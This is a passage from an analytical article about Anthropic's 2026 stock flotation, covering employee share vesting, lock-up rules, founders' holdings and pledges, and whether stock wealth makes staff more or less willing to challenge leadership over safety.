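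The flotation raised $81 billion, or $107 billion including a private sale of shares, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. The flotation reportedly made nearly all of Anthropic's employees millionaires. At $83 a share, an employee needed 12,049 shares for a stake worth $1 million. Many employees may have been granted enough shares, but they do not own the whole grant on the day they join.

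Shares vest, or become the employee's property, in instalments. Coxon would have received his first instalment after six months. If other employees had the same terms, anyone hired after the middle of May had no vested shares when trading began on 19 November. The workforce had more than doubled since February. At $83 a share, an engineer granted 40,000 shares vesting evenly over four years would have a grant worth $3.32 million. If she left after a year, she would keep 10,000 shares worth $830,000 and give up $2.49 million.

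The engineer also can't sell all 10,000 of her vested shares at once, because of a lock-up, an agreement that limits sales for a time after a flotation. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, employees could sell 10% on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its first quarterly results. She could therefore have sold 1,000 shares on the first day, for $83,000 before tax at the flotation price. The rest could lose value while she waits. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives a price of $88.30 at the end of the second day, down from $111.50 when trading opened.

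After those opportunities to sell, most employees must use a trading plan that sets the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many must wait 60 days after making the plan before they can sell. An adviser to Anthropic employees told Business Insider that this could make it easier for executives to discuss sensitive information with staff. If so, Amodei can continue his frank talks after the company is listed. But an engineer who hears something alarming at one of them can't quickly sell her shares before speaking up about it.

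The lock-up also covers former employees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, so employees can't avoid it by resigning. The founders must wait longer and cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each founder, worth about $20 billion per founder at the flotation price. Each founder also planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the flotation, for about $280 million.

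All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, though Mint points out that the pledges are not binding. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that employees had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that Anthropic would match their donations.

### Whether money makes people bolder

Wealth could make employees more independent of leadership, because the threat of losing a salary would matter less to them. An engineer with several million dollars can afford to annoy her manager, spend a year out of work or take a badly paid job at a non-profit. Some early employees have had this freedom for a while. In 2025, Anthropic let people who had worked there for at least two years sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

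Shares that an employee hasn't sold could have the opposite effect. If she persuades leadership to delay a model by six months, she may reduce the value of her own stock and her colleagues'. The 2025 sale valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion and the flotation valued it at about $1.5 trillion, so anyone who sold $2 million of shares in 2025 gave up stock that would have been worth tens of millions.

OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how powerful employees with shares can be. The board fired Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes that the staff who joined the campaign held valuable equity, which his dismissal had put at risk. They had other reasons too, since many liked Altman and the board had explained very little.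 Still, one of the industry's most successful staff revolts protected a chief executive from the board that was supposed to hold him to account.

Something similar could happen at Anthropic, where employees' power to leave is meant to make leadership more careful. If directors chosen by the Trust dismissed Amodei for taking too many risks, employees who admired him and owned a lot of stock might use that power to protect him, by threatening to leave unless he returned.

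Charitable pledges only partly solve this problem. An employee who has promised most of her shares to charity gains less personally from a higher share price, but the charity gains more. If she pledged them to AI safety research or malaria prevention, she may feel a duty to keep the price up. Employees with the largest pledges also have the most Class E votes.

Under both theories, an employee with money in the bank has the financial security to object. The theories differ on employees whose wealth is still in unsold shares, so the months before most employees can sell freely are a good time to compare the two. If wealth makes people bolder, employees with large unsold holdings should object more often than they did before the company went public. If owning shares keeps people quiet, they should object less often than colleagues in similar jobs who own little, and become more outspoken after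 they sell.

Anthropic could test this by comparing shareholdings with anonymous staff surveys taken before and after the dates when parts of the lock-up end. Those dates are useful because Anthropic set them in advance, for reasons unrelated to any particular dispute. A rise in resignations would not be enough evidence, because some people will retire. Researchers would need to know whether those who left had asked for more caution while they worked there.

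There is little evidence so far on how employees' stock affects their willingness to leave or speak out. Vendrov and Coxon left before any of their stock had vested, so money doesn't keep everyone at the company. The July letter on pacing is a poor test, because employees risked little by signing what Amodei had signed. Axios reported employees' fears about unreleased models five days after the shares began trading, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much stock those employees owned.

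### Whether a listed company needs its staff more

In some ways, going public has made Anthropic's leaders less dependent on their employees. They have $107 billion in new money, and they can offer recruits shares with a public market price. They also expect AI to do more of the work. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote 90% of its code contributions in September, and Mowshowitz describes the company's core business plan as using AI to improve AI.

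Public investors also lack the power to back employees against Anthropic's leadership. Anthropic warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. They cannot remove Amodei over a famous researcher's resignation or a delay to a profitable model.

But if a senior researcher now resigns and says that Anthropic's next model is unsafe, the share price could fall that afternoon, making every colleague poorer and Anthropic's job offers less attractive. Leadership may therefore try harder to keep such researchers content, or at least quiet. Stock will also become less effective at retaining them, because as the lock-up ends, the early employees who know most about training frontier models will be able to sell enough shares to live on.

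The flotation has therefore probably made leadership less dependent on most employees. But for the next year or two, leadership may depend more on the few dozen it can't replace, because they will soon be able to afford to retire.
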